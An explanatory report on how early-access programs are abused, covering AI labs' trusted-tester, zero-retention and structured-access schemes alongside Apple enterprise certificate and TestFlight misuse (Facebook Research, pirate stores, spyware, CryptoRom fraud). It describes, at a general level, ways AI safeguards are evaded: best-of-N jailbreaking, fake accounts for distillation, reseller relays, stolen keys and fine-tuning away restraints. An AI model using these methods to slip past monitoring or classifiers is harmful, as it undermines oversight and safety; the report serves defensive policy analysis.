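# How trusted-tester and early-access programs for frontier AI models can be abused

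## How early access, vetting and revocation work

App platforms and AI developers check most products before the public can get them, but both let approved people skip some or all of the normal review or safeguards. An official route of this kind is an exception channel. Apple runs TestFlight, which distributes beta versions of apps to testers, and issues enterprise certificates, signing credentials that let a company install in-house apps on iPhones without the App Store. AI labs have trusted testers, people or organisations that get a model before its public release or get a less restricted version than the public does. A trusted tester may be a lone security researcher or a bank with thousands of staff.

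People have abused early-access channels for both apps and models, mostly by obtaining or borrowing an approval and using it for a purpose the approver never agreed to. What can happen next differs between apps and models, mainly because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but not a file that somebody has copied.

### Why reviews need exceptions

Companies review a product before release because a flaw does less damage while few people have the product. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limited the first model of a new, more capable class to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It opened a version to everyone in June, after building safeguards it considered strong enough. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, which are automated filters that flag or block dangerous-looking requests or answers. When a classifier flags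 a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older, weaker model answers instead. Anthropic set the filters cautiously, so they also catch some harmless requests.

Testing is the most obvious reason to let people bypass a review. A developer cannot find out how strangers will use a product without letting some of them use it. OpenAI (2020) opened its GPT-3 language models in a private beta because it could not anticipate every consequence of a general launch. Another reason is to distribute in-house tools, such as a warehouse firm's stock-counting app, which do not belong in a public store. Apple reserves its enterprise program for such apps when its other distribution routes are unsuitable.

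A request to find a software vulnerability can read the same whether the person wants to patch it or exploit it, so a filter that stops attackers also stops defenders. This is the rationale for Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which gave firms that maintain critical software early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers who study a model's harms may also need the model before release, or with its filters off, to find anything worth reporting.

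### The five steps

An applicant requests an exception in the name of an organisation and for a stated purpose. Apple requires anyone applying to its enterprise program to have legal authority to bind their company, which must be a legal entity with at least 100 employees. The applicant may be false, such as a shell company, an invented researcher or someone using a stolen identity. The requirements for an ordinary AI account are much looser. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, distillation (extracting a model's abilities from its answers, for instance to train a competitor) often uses thousands of fake accounts.

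Vetting comes next and covers identity, affiliation and purpose. Apple asks for a D-U-N-S number (a nine-digit business identifier from Dun & Bradstreet), a public website on the company's own domain, and an interview. The number and the website show that the company exists. Apple can use the interview to ask what the company intends, but this depends heavily on honest answers. A real company that misstates its purpose is therefore harder to catch than a fake one. Facebook, for example, was a genuine company, and it used its in-house certificate to put an app on outsiders' phones. Purposes also change after approval, which is presumably why Apple verifies members again at renewal and evaluates them in between.

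Approved users receive a credential, which may be a certificate, an account, a hardware key or an API key. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the provider's servers, and the key is a string of characters included with each request. A valid key usually works for whoever holds it, and holders lend, sell and lose their keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports thefts of business customers' credentials, which are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A reseller relay sells access by sending many customers' requests to a lab's model through accounts the lab believes belong to someone else, so any vetting the lab did doesn't cover the people sending the requests.

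Platforms often let the party they have just vetted control this step. Apple makes each enterprise member responsible for ensuring that only employees can download the member's apps. With TestFlight, the developer picks the testers, including up to 10,000 from outside the company. The developer can also recruit testers through a public link, which doesn't require their contact information, according to Apple's *Beta testing made simple with TestFlight*.

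Some early-access arrangements rely on users to report their own activity, so misuse can go unnoticed. When OpenAI lent its GPT-2 language model to outside researchers in 2019, the contract required them to report on their work every four weeks, according to the summary in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). A lab that runs the model itself can inspect requests directly, though a single request may reveal little. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. A reviewer has to see many of these attempts together to recognize the pattern.

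The last step is revocation, the withdrawal of access already granted. Some access ends automatically. A TestFlight build becomes unavailable to testers after 90 days, according to Apple's *TestFlight Overview*, and the GPT-2 contract lapsed at the end of the evaluation period. Revocation for misconduct is slower because somebody has to notice the misconduct first. Under the GPT-2 contract, a partner in material breach then had 30 days from written notice to fix the breach. Even a prompt ban may not last, because it only cancels a credential, and the person who held it can apply again under another name or buy access from a relay. How long the ban lasts depends on how hard it is to get through the application and vetting a second time.

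### Four kinds of AI access

A lab's ability to monitor use and revoke access depends mostly on where the model runs. With a hosted model, the customer receives answers but not a copy of the model.

The simplest kind of early access is to a hosted model before its release. The lab's systems can examine prompts and answers as they pass through, and usually afterwards too. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for at least 30 days. The lab can cut off one tester or all of them. In 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely and later restored them. But a lab cannot take back what testers have already received, such as working code or a list of software flaws.

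Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs, which limits how much of the customer's activity the lab can review. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. Anthropic's *Covered Models* makes clear that classifiers still run on ZDR traffic and that the lab can still enforce its rules. But safety systems compatible with ZDR have judged each interaction on its own, a limit that OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges. They may therefore miss an attack split into hundreds of small pieces.

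Both companies spent the second half of 2026 working on a compromise in which the customer stores the logs and automated systems search them for patterns. In Anthropic's version, flags go only to the customer, whose staff handle them. In OpenAI's version, the company also receives each flag's category and severity, but not the content. Sending flags only to the customer should work well against someone using a stolen key, but it looks much weaker against a customer who intends to misuse the model.

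Zero data retention (ZDR) is an exception that is approved and revoked separately. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises to notify the customer in writing first, which is fair to honest businesses but would also alert a dishonest customer.

Access to a hosted model with fewer refusals is a different sort of privilege, because the recipient may be using a model that everyone else already has. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can get, as the same model with different levels of safeguards. The lab can see as much of a Mythos user's traffic as of anyone else's under the same retention terms, but it gives up the automatic block. Requests that a classifier would have diverted now go through, and the lab has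 to infer from the logs, or ask, whether a penetration test (a trial break-in) had the system owner's consent. The lab can easily withdraw the privilege by returning the user to the standard version. It can also choose which safeguards to lift. Anthropic's planned biology program of June 2026 would have lifted the biology and chemistry safeguards and left the cyber ones in place.

Through a fine-tuning API, a customer trains a hosted model further on their own data, while the lab keeps the resulting weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The lab can examine the training data and later requests, and it can stop serving the altered model. OpenAI does not offer ZDR for fine-tuning jobs and stores their data until someone deletes it, so it can see more of a fine-tuning customer's data than an ordinary ZDR customer's. But fine-tuning can remove restraints that the lab trained into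 the model, and the lab may not be able to tell from the training examples how the finished model will behave.

Once a developer gives someone a copy of a model's weights, that person can run the model independently, and the developer cannot see how it is used or take it back. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) gives two reasons why careful selection of recipients does not solve this: a donor of information cannot later revoke it, and recipients pass it on. Developers can add time-limited licence keys or encrypt the weights, but he considers such methods less secure than hosting the model, and they give the developer no direct way to monitor use. A contract may bind the first recipient but does little to restrain people who obtain the weights later. The one remaining limit is the computing infrastructure that anyone needs to serve a model from its weights, as Solaiman, Bommasani and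 colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release*.

A hosted program can suddenly end up in the same position as one that distributes weights, because the weights can leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022 and planned to release the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted launch.

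### Early history, 2019 to 2022

Staged access, the release of a model to successively larger groups, became a subject of public debate with GPT-2. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

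During those nine months OpenAI worked with research groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Partners received the model itself under contract, a secure interface for sampling its text, or both. The contract limited each partner to approved uses, forbade sharing the model with third parties, and gave OpenAI 30 days to review any manuscript for safety before submission. Solaiman and colleagues recognised in 2019 that every extra partner raises the chance of a hack or a leak.

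OpenAI found little sign that GPT-2 was being misused when it monitored public forums where low-skilled abusers might talk, but it admitted that state-backed groups are much harder to observe. Meanwhile, students at two universities had independently replicated GPT-2, and one group published its version. The staged release allowed time for study but gave OpenAI no control over any version already released.

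OpenAI reversed the arrangement with GPT-3 in June 2020, keeping the weights and selling access through an API. It did this partly to earn money and partly so that it could respond to misuse. It approved customers and uses one by one. Before an application went live, reviewers asked how open-ended it was, who its end users were and how the developer would deal with misuse. A separate program for academics drew tens of thousands of applicants for a very limited number of places. Two years later, OpenAI reported that misuse had often taken different forms from the ones it feared most, which suggests that a vetting questionnaire designed around known fears may miss other kinds of misuse.

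People already disagreed about who should choose the early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to pick them. Part of the worry was that auditors might soften their findings if the developer could end their access over an unflattering result.

In 2022, Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named the API approach "structured access" and set out a theory of it. Structured access lets people use a model as a tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. It needs use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from removing the use controls. GPT-3 met this standard, but Shevlane classed GPT-2 as "selective disclosure" instead. He thought that approach was a poor fit for dual-use software because users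 end up knowing either too little to run it or enough to do anything with it.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane's answer was to put access decisions inside a wider framework, with government standards or an independent hub that hosts many developers' models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would similarly have regulating bodies, rather than developers, administer the tiers. Shevlane's proposal is less helpful for identifying users. It rightly counts the ability to require logins as an advantage of hosting, but a login identifies only an account. Stolen keys, fake accounts and reseller relays all hide who is using that account.

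### Four questions for each case

Four questions make it possible to compare a misused iPhone certificate with a misused AI account.

The platform or lab often checked a company rather than the employee, contractor or customer of that company who did the damage.

What did the credential allow? This means what it made technically possible, which may be a good deal more than the agreement permitted.

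The platform, the customer or a journalist may be the first to notice abuse, after an hour or after a year. If the people running a program learn of abuse from the news, the program has a monitoring problem, however good its vetting is.

Revoking a credential prevents its future use but does not affect copied weights, answers already delivered or any second account. It may also cut off people who did nothing wrong.

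## Apple's enterprise certificates and the Facebook Research app

All four questions have reasonably full public answers for Apple's enterprise program. Reporters and security researchers examined the program closely in 2019, after Facebook used its enterprise certificate to put a monitoring app on the phones of people who had never worked for Facebook.

### How an in-house app gets onto a phone

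A company in the program signs each app with its certificate, and an iPhone uses the signature to identify the company responsible. The company can distribute the app outside the App Store, either by installing it remotely on phones it manages or by offering it on a website it designs itself. When a user taps the download link on the website, the phone fetches a short file containing the app's address and installs the app from there.

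If the company doesn't manage the phone, the owner has to find the company's name in the settings and tap to trust it before the app will open. Any other app from the same developer then opens straight away, according to Apple's *Install custom enterprise apps on iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*. Since iOS 18 the owner also has to restart the phone, a small obstacle for somebody following a stranger's instructions.

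None of these steps checks whether the phone belongs to an employee. A valid signature works on any iPhone, so the credential can be used to install the app on phones that the agreement doesn't cover. The app still runs inside the sandbox, the technical restrictions that iOS places on every app. It skips only the App Store review, in which someone at Apple would ask what the app is for.

The first time anyone opens the app, the phone checks with an Apple server that the certificate is still valid. If Apple has revoked it, the app won't launch. The phone stores the result for three to seven days and checks again only after that period has ended and the owner has restarted the phone. Because Apple also controls the device, it can disable an app that someone has already copied, which an AI lab can't do with weights it has handed out.

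Apple required little from applicants for an enterprise certificate in 2019. A developer filled in an online form, paid $299 a year, supplied a D-U-N-S business number and pledged to build apps only for employees, according to MacRumors (2019). Applicants also had to confirm that they had legal authority to register the business and owned an up-to-date Mac. Apple provided a tool for looking up any company's D-U-N-S number, and an applicant could copy nearly everything on the form from another company's public records. Apple phoned one to four weeks later, and a dishonest applicant had only to repeat the pledge, according to Naked Security's *Apple phone users targeted with hardcore porn and gambling apps*.

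### Facebook Research and Screenwise Meter

Facebook's dispute with Apple began over an earlier app, Onavo Protect, which was a VPN, a service that routes a phone's internet traffic through the provider's servers. Facebook offered it from 2013 as a way to keep web activity private, and used it to collect data on how people used competitors such as Twitter, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In June 2018 Apple barred apps from collecting data about the use of other apps. Onavo Protect left the App Store that August, according to TechRadar's *Facebook paid users to install a VPN that spies on them*. Facebook told the security news site Threatpost that it had pulled the app itself.

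By then Facebook was already running a similar app elsewhere. Since 2016 it had paid people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install Facebook Research on an iPhone or Android phone. EFF says Facebook released this app after the Onavo ban, but Threatpost and TechRadar both give the 2016 date, about two years before the ban. Facebook therefore didn't build the app to get around the ban, but it kept the app running after Apple had objected to Onavo.

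A VPN provider can see which sites a phone contacts, but encryption normally hides what passes between them. Facebook got around this by having users install a root certificate, separate from the enterprise certificate that got the app onto their phones. A phone uses root certificates to decide whether a server is genuine. By adding its own, Facebook could place itself between the phone and, say, a bank, and read most of the encrypted traffic without either end detecting it. Facebook also asked users for screenshots of their Amazon order history.

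Three app-testing firms, BetaBound, uTest and Applause, recruited the users. They advertised "Project Atlas" without mentioning Facebook Research until people clicked through, and some of the ads ran on Instagram and Snapchat. TechCrunch, the technology news site that broke the story, suggested that Facebook had deliberately avoided TestFlight because Apple reviews apps there and might have rejected this one.

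Facebook replied that there was nothing secret about an app called Facebook Research, that all participants had given permission, and that under 5 percent of them were teenagers, all with signed parental consent forms. Will Strafach, who analysed the app for TechCrunch, thought most people couldn't reasonably consent because nobody could explain to them how much power they were handing over. Consent matters a great deal for privacy, but it doesn't affect whether Facebook broke Apple's rules, since the program covered employees and the participants were members of the public.

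TechCrunch published its report on Tuesday, 29 January 2019. Facebook withdrew the iPhone app, but Apple revoked the company's certificate on Wednesday, calling Facebook's use of the program "a clear breach" of the agreement. Google had also been paying members of the public to let it monitor their phones, through an app called Screenwise Meter. Google apologised and withdrew the app, and Apple revoked Google's certificate on Thursday.

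Every in-house iPhone app at Facebook and Google stopped working, as Meyer (2019) describes in *Apple Makes Nice With Google and Facebook*. Engineers lost access to test versions of unreleased apps, and other staff lost access to bus timetables and lunch menus. Late on Thursday both companies confirmed that Apple was restoring their certificates. Facebook had been cut off for about a day and Google for less. Neither Apple nor the two companies publicly explained the quick settlement.

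### Borrowed names and replacement certificates

Facebook and Google had at least used certificates in their own names. About two weeks later, TechCrunch's Josh Constine reported that many others had not. Over a week, TechCrunch downloaded and verified 12 pornography apps and 12 real-money gambling apps that used enterprise certificates. Apple bans both kinds from the App Store. TechCrunch had found thousands of websites offering enterprise apps and examined only a sample, according to 9to5Mac's *Gambling and porn apps caught being distributed under Apple's Enterprise Certificates program*. TechCrunch found abuse easily, but it couldn't determine what share of members abused the program because nobody outside Apple knew how many members there were.

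Some developers had apparently passed the vetting by lying about their plans, often under company names that revealed nothing. Others seem to have forged or stolen the identity of an unrelated business. Dragon Gaming's certificate was in the name of an American gravel supplier. The certificate for the pornography app AVBobo named a cabinet and furniture maker in Fresno, and another app's named a district information centre in Nanjing. Apple had confirmed that these organisations existed.

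Certificates were also sold on a black market, particularly in China, so a developer could get one without applying. Apple's *App Store stopped more than $1.5 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2021) describes another method, in which fraudsters manipulate an employee of a genuine company into leaking its credentials. Checks at enrolment, however thorough, would not catch either method.

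Apple disabled some of the 24 apps before TechCrunch published its report, but at least nine still worked on the day of publication. Apple wouldn't say how the developers had passed its vetting or whether it carried out routine audits. It promised to terminate the certificates of anyone who abused them and said it was "continuously evaluating the cases of misuse".

Reuters' *Software pirates use Apple tech to put hacked apps on iPhones* (2019), published the same week, investigated four distributors of pirated apps: TutuApp, Panda Helper, AppValley and TweakBox. Their offerings included an ad-free version of Spotify and a free copy of Minecraft. They used certificates in the names of legitimate businesses, and several had posed as a subsidiary of China Mobile. Apple banned some of them after a reporter contacted the company, but they were back within days on different certificates. The operators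 of CryptoRom, a fraud that combines fake romances with fake investment apps, also used enterprise signatures.

### Exodus and Hermit

Spyware makers had more reason than most to avoid a review. In April 2019 the security company Lookout described an iPhone version of Exodus, a surveillance tool apparently built for sale to police and other state agencies. Its researchers had studied the Android version for about a year when they found the iPhone apps on the same servers. The attackers distributed the apps through fake support sites for two mobile carriers, Wind Tre in Italy and TMCell in Turkmenistan. Each app looked like a carrier's help app and asked users to keep it installed and stay near Wi-Fi so that an operator could reach them.

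The app copied contacts, photos, videos and location data, and its operators could record sound remotely. According to Lookout's *Phishing Sites Distributing IOS & Android Surveillanceware*, it did this with functions that Apple documents for ordinary developers. The iPhone version contained no code that exploited software flaws. All the copies carried certificates associated with Connexxa, an Italian company that had also owned servers used by early Android versions. Lookout informed Apple, which revoked the certificates. This blocked new installations and stopped existing copies from running, but it couldn't recover data already taken.

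The same method still worked three years later. In June 2022, Lookout (2022) identified spyware it called Hermit, which it attributed to the Italian vendor RCS Lab and a suspected front company. Google published an analysis of the iPhone app later that month. Google believes that in some cases the attackers got the target's internet provider to cut off the phone's mobile data. They then texted the target a link to an app that would supposedly restore it.

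The attackers had "simply followed Apple instructions" for distributing in-house apps, according to Google's *Spyware vendor targets users in Italy and Kazakhstan*. They signed the app with a certificate belonging to 3-1 Mobile SRL, a company enrolled in the enterprise program. Unlike the iPhone version of Exodus, this app carried six exploits for gaining wider control of the phone, which let it copy files such as the user's WhatsApp database. Google thought two of the exploits used flaws that were not publicly known when it discovered them. Apple later revoked all the accounts and certificates associated with Hermit, according to The Mac Observer's *Apple Shuts Down Hermit Spyware Distributed as Fake Enterprise App*.

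### Who felt the penalty

Revoking a certificate disables every app signed with it. Apple warns its members about this and advises them to revoke a certificate only as a last resort, when they have lost the private key or think someone has compromised the certificate. To restore its in-house apps, a company has to distribute new versions signed with a new certificate, according to Apple's *Certificates overview*.

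This made the penalty severe for Facebook, which had many legitimate apps that depended on the certificate. It also affected employees who had nothing to do with the research project. If Apple had been able to disable only the research app, it could have spared them, but the penalty would have had almost no effect on Facebook, which had already agreed to withdraw that app. The penalty hurt Facebook because it disrupted unrelated work. It is hard to say whether one day of that disruption would deter a company of Facebook's size, but the prospect of a month probably would.

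The pirate distributors had no other business for Apple to interrupt. They charged $13 or more a year for a premium version of their services, so 23 subscribers would cover a new $299 membership. Together they had more than 600,000 followers on Twitter. Even if a black-market certificate cost several times that fee, a popular distributor could treat replacing revoked certificates as a routine expense. The distributors advertised the premium versions as more stable than the free ones, which may partly mean that the premium versions kept working better when Apple revoked a certificate.

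Revoking a certificate stops a pirate app store only until it gets another, which took days in the cases Reuters reported. Amine Hambaba, head of security at the software firm Shape Security, told Reuters that nothing stopped these distributors from doing it again through another developer account. Revocation worked somewhat better for victims of the Exodus and Hermit spyware, because an operator with a new certificate still has to persuade each target to install the app again, while a pirate store's customers return on their own.

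Apple doesn't seem to have been the first to notice any of these cases. Journalists exposed the research apps, the pornography and gambling apps and the pirate stores, and security researchers at Lookout and Google found the spyware. The list is biased toward cases Apple missed, because abuse that it catches quietly seldom makes the news. Still, Facebook Research wasn't hard to find, since it ran for at least two years and Facebook's partners advertised it on Instagram.

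Apple had no way of tracking the distribution of enterprise apps in real time, according to Reuters. It did have some information, because every phone contacts an Apple server the first time its owner opens one of these apps. A small firm whose certificate was used on half a million phones ought to stand out. But Facebook had so many employees that a few thousand extra phones might not have looked strange. Targeted spyware is even harder to spot by volume, because a certificate used on 20 phones looks like an ordinary small company's.

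### What Apple changed, and whether it worked

Apple made one change almost immediately, confirming in February 2019 that it would require two-factor authentication (a code sent to a phone in addition to a password) for all developer accounts by the end of the month. This helps protect accounts from stolen passwords but doesn't stop a member from deliberately signing a stranger's app.

The entry requirements are now much stricter than those reporters described in 2019, although the fee is still $299. Apple requires applicants to have at least 100 employees and complete an interview, and it no longer accepts trade names or branches of a larger organisation. It also tries to confirm that TestFlight, the App Store or another standard route wouldn't meet the applicant's needs. Members must have systems to protect their credentials.

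At renewal, Apple asks each member for details of its organisation, its software and how it distributes that software. A company that no longer qualifies can move to the standard developer program and distribute its apps privately there, after a review that usually takes 24 to 48 hours. If it lets its membership lapse instead, its existing apps keep running for another 90 days. Ending access this way is slower than revocation, but it gives an honest company time to move its staff to the privately distributed apps. The renewal check also reduces the number of certificates in circulation, leaving fewer to steal or sell.

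These rules seem to address some of the 2019 cases better than others. A company with three employees and no website can no longer get in, which should keep out the simplest shell companies. Someone impersonating a real business now has to pass an interview in that business's name, which is harder than repeating a pledge but still possible. Checks on a company don't stop insiders from leaking its credentials. Facebook would pass all of these checks, so only a check on what it was distributing could have caught it.

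Apple's published counts show no decline, but they don't settle whether abuse has fallen. In 2021 Apple reported blocking more than 3.2 million instances of illicitly distributed enterprise apps in a single month. The equivalent figure was 3.3 million in *App Store stopped nearly $1.5 billion in fraudulent transactions in 2021* (2022). It was nearly 3.9 million in *App Store stopped more than $2 billion in fraudulent transactions in 2022* (2023) and nearly 3.8 million in *App Store stopped over $7 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2024). By then the wording had shifted from "instances" to attempts to install or launch an app, so the four numbers may not measure quite the same thing.

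Apple's *The App Store prevented more than $9 billion in fraudulent transactions* (2025) gives a broader count of nearly 4.6 million attempts in a month, covering all apps distributed outside the App Store and approved marketplaces, whether or not they used an enterprise certificate. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) gives 2.9 million on the same definition. This drop of more than a third is the best sign of improvement in the series, but it compares only two single months.

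A count of blocked attempts rises when Apple gets better at blocking or when more people try to install forbidden apps, and it misses every app that gets through. Pixel Envy's *Apple Gets Its Annual Fraud Prevention Headlines* also points out that the apps in the broad count aren't necessarily fraudulent or pirated.

Apple also reports how many apps it finds and blocks on pirate storefronts. That number fell from nearly 110,000 in the 2021 report to just over 10,000 in the 2025 report, then rose to 28,000 in 2026. Pirate stores have probably become smaller since 2019, or at least harder to find, but it is unknown how much of that is due to stricter vetting.

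### The objection to Apple's power

EFF strongly condemned Facebook's app, but it also thought Apple's response exposed a separate problem, which was that Apple could effectively ban an app for close to a billion people. It accused Apple of having used its control of the App Store for arbitrary, anticompetitive and censorious ends. EFF also did not want people to conclude that installing apps from outside the store was dangerous in itself. Researchers use custom root certificates to see what an app secretly sends its maker, and have caught apps leaking health information that way. EFF wanted legislatures to limit what companies may do with personal data, rather than leave users to depend on one large technology company punishing another.

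The events of that week support both sides. Some observers remarked that Apple had become the most effective privacy regulator in the United States, and it did stop within days a practice that American law had allowed for years. It then restored both companies' certificates without explaining what, if anything, they had promised in return, though a regulator would normally have to publish its reasons. Apple's ability to revoke certificates did help victims of Exodus and Hermit, who would have gained nothing by waiting for a new data protection law.

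Stricter vetting has increased the imbalance EFF described in one respect, because Apple now makes more decisions about who gets a certificate. Apple reserves the right to reject any application or revoke any certificate at its sole discretion. In *Apple Developer Enterprise Program Enrollment*, a post on Apple's developer forum, one applicant complains that Apple rejected its application without giving a specific reason and didn't reply to several support requests. The applicant wanted to distribute apps to its own employees and offered to supply whatever documents Apple required. This is a single unverified complaint, and Apple may have had good reasons, but the applicant had no way to find out what they were.

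## TestFlight and Google Play beta testing

Apple steers companies away from its enterprise program if TestFlight would meet their needs, and some fraudsters have also switched to TestFlight. It is more restrictive than an enterprise certificate, because Apple reviews some of what developers distribute through it and each build (an uploaded copy of an app) stops working after 90 days. Neither restriction does much to stop a fraud that can be over in weeks.

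### What TestFlight allows

TestFlight lets up to 100 internal testers install a build without any review. These testers hold a role such as Admin, Developer or Marketing in the developer's account with Apple. Each app can also have up to 10,000 external testers, who can be anyone, but Apple has to approve the first build before they can install it.

Apple checks that first build against its App Review Guidelines. Later builds may not need a full review, but Apple's *Invite external testers* limits this to builds of the same version. A developer can submit up to six builds for review in 24 hours.

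Security researchers often describe the external review as lighter than the App Store's. Chandraiah (2022) presented this as a common belief in *CryptoRom Bitcoin swindlers continue to target vulnerable iPhone and Android users*, a report for the security company Sophos, and linked to a question-and-answer thread about it. Apple's current documentation supports this description only for later builds. Chandraiah also wrote that public links need review but email invitations don't. Under Apple's current rules, the requirement depends on whether the tester belongs to the developer's team, so an outsider invited by email still can't install anything until Apple has approved the first build.

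Anyone with a public link can pass it on, and people who join this way are anonymous to the developer, who sees only their installation date, sessions and crashes. The 90-day limit applies to each build separately, so a developer can keep testers for longer by uploading a new one.

### CryptoRom and the market in signatures

The best-documented abuse of TestFlight is the CryptoRom romance and investment fraud, which Sophos has followed since early 2021. A fraudster meets the victim on a dating app such as Bumble, Tinder or Grindr, moves the conversation to a messaging service and eventually recommends an app for trading cryptocurrency. The app is fake, and the operators control every figure it shows. The victim invests a little, sees a profit and may withdraw some money. After the victim has made much larger deposits, the operators freeze the account and demand a "tax" of 20 percent of the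 supposed profit before they will release any money.

The operators first had to get an unreviewed app onto the victim's iPhone. Early on they used ad-hoc distribution, which lets a developer install an app directly on a limited number of devices. Commercial "Super Signature" services did this through personal developer accounts and needed the identifier of each victim's phone. By October 2021 the operators were also using enterprise signatures, which reach many more devices, according to Sophos' *CryptoRom fake iOS cryptocurrency apps hit US, European victims*. In March 2022 Chandraiah reported that they had added TestFlight.

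Fraudsters didn't need to learn how TestFlight worked, because other businesses sold "TestFlight Signature" as a hosted service. The customer supplied a finished app and the seller distributed it. If somebody flagged the app, the customer could start again with another seller. Chandraiah found that some malicious developers preferred this to the other kinds of signature because it cost a bit less and looked more legitimate, since the victim installed the app through Apple's own TestFlight app. The arrangement also put a middleman between Apple and the fraudster, much like a reseller relay.

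Signatures were already cheap in 2021, when Sophos found services selling them for a couple of hundred dollars, with more stable versions priced higher. Sophos thought the fraudsters probably preferred the cheaper ones, which were easy to replace when Apple blocked them. One victim in Britain lost £20,000 (about $25,000 by Sophos' conversion), enough to buy more than a hundred signatures.

Displacement, in which enforcement against one method moves abuse to another, may explain only part of this pattern. Sophos believed that Apple's crackdown on enterprise certificates had slowed their abuse and pushed malicious developers toward more targeted uses. But the methods overlapped, and the price and appearance of TestFlight Signature would have attracted customers even without the crackdown. Most of the iPhone users Chandraiah spoke to had received web clips from the operators, rather than TestFlight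 or enterprise apps. Web clips are home screen icons that look like apps but open a web page, so closing TestFlight would not have protected these victims.

TestFlight may even have made the fraud more persuasive. In *Beware bogus Betas*, Ducklin suspected that victims would take the extra steps as a sign of privileged access to something new, and that some would assume Apple had vetted the app. The 90-day limit was little help, because the operators would either have updated the app or disappeared with the money well before it ran out.

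Some individuals lost large sums. One victim told Chandraiah of investing about $1,004,000 in retirement savings and loans. The victim's online friend claimed to have put in enough to raise their joint stake to $4 million, according to Sophos' *Crypto-trading Scam Demands Thousands of Dollars in Fake “Profit Tax”* (2022). The operators then reported a $3.13 million profit and demanded $625,000 in tax. In news reports that Sophos collected in 2021, other victims had lost £63,000 and £35,000. Neither they nor the person who lost £20,000 had recovered the money. One bitcoin address that a victim shared with Sophos had received more than $1.39 million.

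Sophos didn't break these losses down by channel, and the 2021 figures predate its first report of TestFlight abuse, so they indicate how much the fraud earned overall but not how much came through TestFlight.

Sophos learned of many of the apps from victims, who wrote to it after reading its earlier articles. It passed the details to Apple in 2021 and had received no response when it published its October report. The operators' websites shared a template and differed only in their brand names, icons and addresses, probably so that the operators could quickly replace a blocked site.

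### The FBI's warning and GoldPickaxe

On 14 August 2023 the FBI warned the public about criminals who hide malicious code in beta apps. It described the same approach through dating and networking apps, followed by a fake cryptocurrency exchange. Some of the apps could also steal personal information or take over the phone. The warning gave no figures for victims or losses and named no companies. But Ducklin, in *FBI warns about scams that lure you in as a mobile beta-tester*, thought a main attraction of beta testing was that it gets software from outside the App Store onto iPhones.

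Apple reviews at least the first build that outside testers receive through TestFlight, so the FBI's statement in *Cyber Criminals Targeting Victims through Mobile Beta-Testing Applications* that beta apps "typically are not subject to" mobile operating systems' review processes is too sweeping. The FBI also advised people to check customer reviews before downloading an app, which is sensible in a store but of little use in TestFlight, because testers send their feedback to the developer.

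The clearest example of displacement came six months later, in February 2024, when the security company Group-IB described GoldPickaxe. This malware for iPhones and Android phones posed as Thai government apps, including one for pensions. It prompted users to scan their faces and photograph their identity cards, and it intercepted their text messages. Group-IB attributed it to a Chinese-speaking group it named GoldFactory.

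The group first distributed the iPhone version through TestFlight. After the app was removed, it began persuading victims to install a mobile device management (MDM) profile, according to Group-IB's *Gold Rush is back to APAC*. Companies use these profiles to control employees' phones remotely. The trade news site SecurityWeek also reported that the group changed its method after Apple acted. Neither method exploited a software flaw, since victims granted every permission themselves.

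Apple's removal of the app probably protected some people. Sophos reported that in CryptoRom cases, many potential victims grew suspicious when they couldn't download a supposedly legitimate app directly and had to install a profile first. But anyone who installed GoldFactory's profile was in more danger than a TestFlight user would have been, because MDM lets whoever controls it install apps, track the phone and erase it.

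Group-IB concluded that the group used the face scans to make deepfakes that could get past a bank's checks. It had not seen a documented theft of this kind, but Thai police confirmed that criminals were installing banking apps on their own Android phones and using captured face scans to get into victims' accounts. A Vietnamese victim lost more than $40,000 after a malicious app requested a face scan. Group-IB thought GoldPickaxe was most likely responsible but had no direct evidence that the malware had reached Vietnam.

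### Google's rule on testers

Google Play, by contrast, requires some developers to run a beta test before they can publish. In *Ensuring high-quality apps on Google Play*, Gluck (2023) announced that anyone opening a new personal developer account would first have to test an app with at least 20 people for two weeks. The rule covers accounts created after 13 November 2023. In December 2024 Google reduced the number to 12 because developers with small audiences had struggled to recruit 20.

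This is a closed test, in which the developer chooses who takes part. The 12 testers must stay enrolled for 14 consecutive days. The developer then applies to publish and answers questions about how easy it was to find testers, whether they used all the features and what they thought of the app. Google usually decides within seven days, and can require more testing if too few people enrolled or the testers hardly used the app.

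Google presented the rule mainly as a way to improve quality. According to Gluck, apps whose developers used Google's testing tools had on average three times as many installs and three times the user engagement of apps whose developers didn't. This is weak evidence for compulsory testing, because developers who test voluntarily are probably more careful or better funded. Google's *App testing requirements for new personal developer accounts* adds that the questions about the test help prevent malware and fraud. Twelve testers can tell a developer that an app crashes, but they are unlikely to discover a fraud that starts after publication, and they report to the developer anyway.

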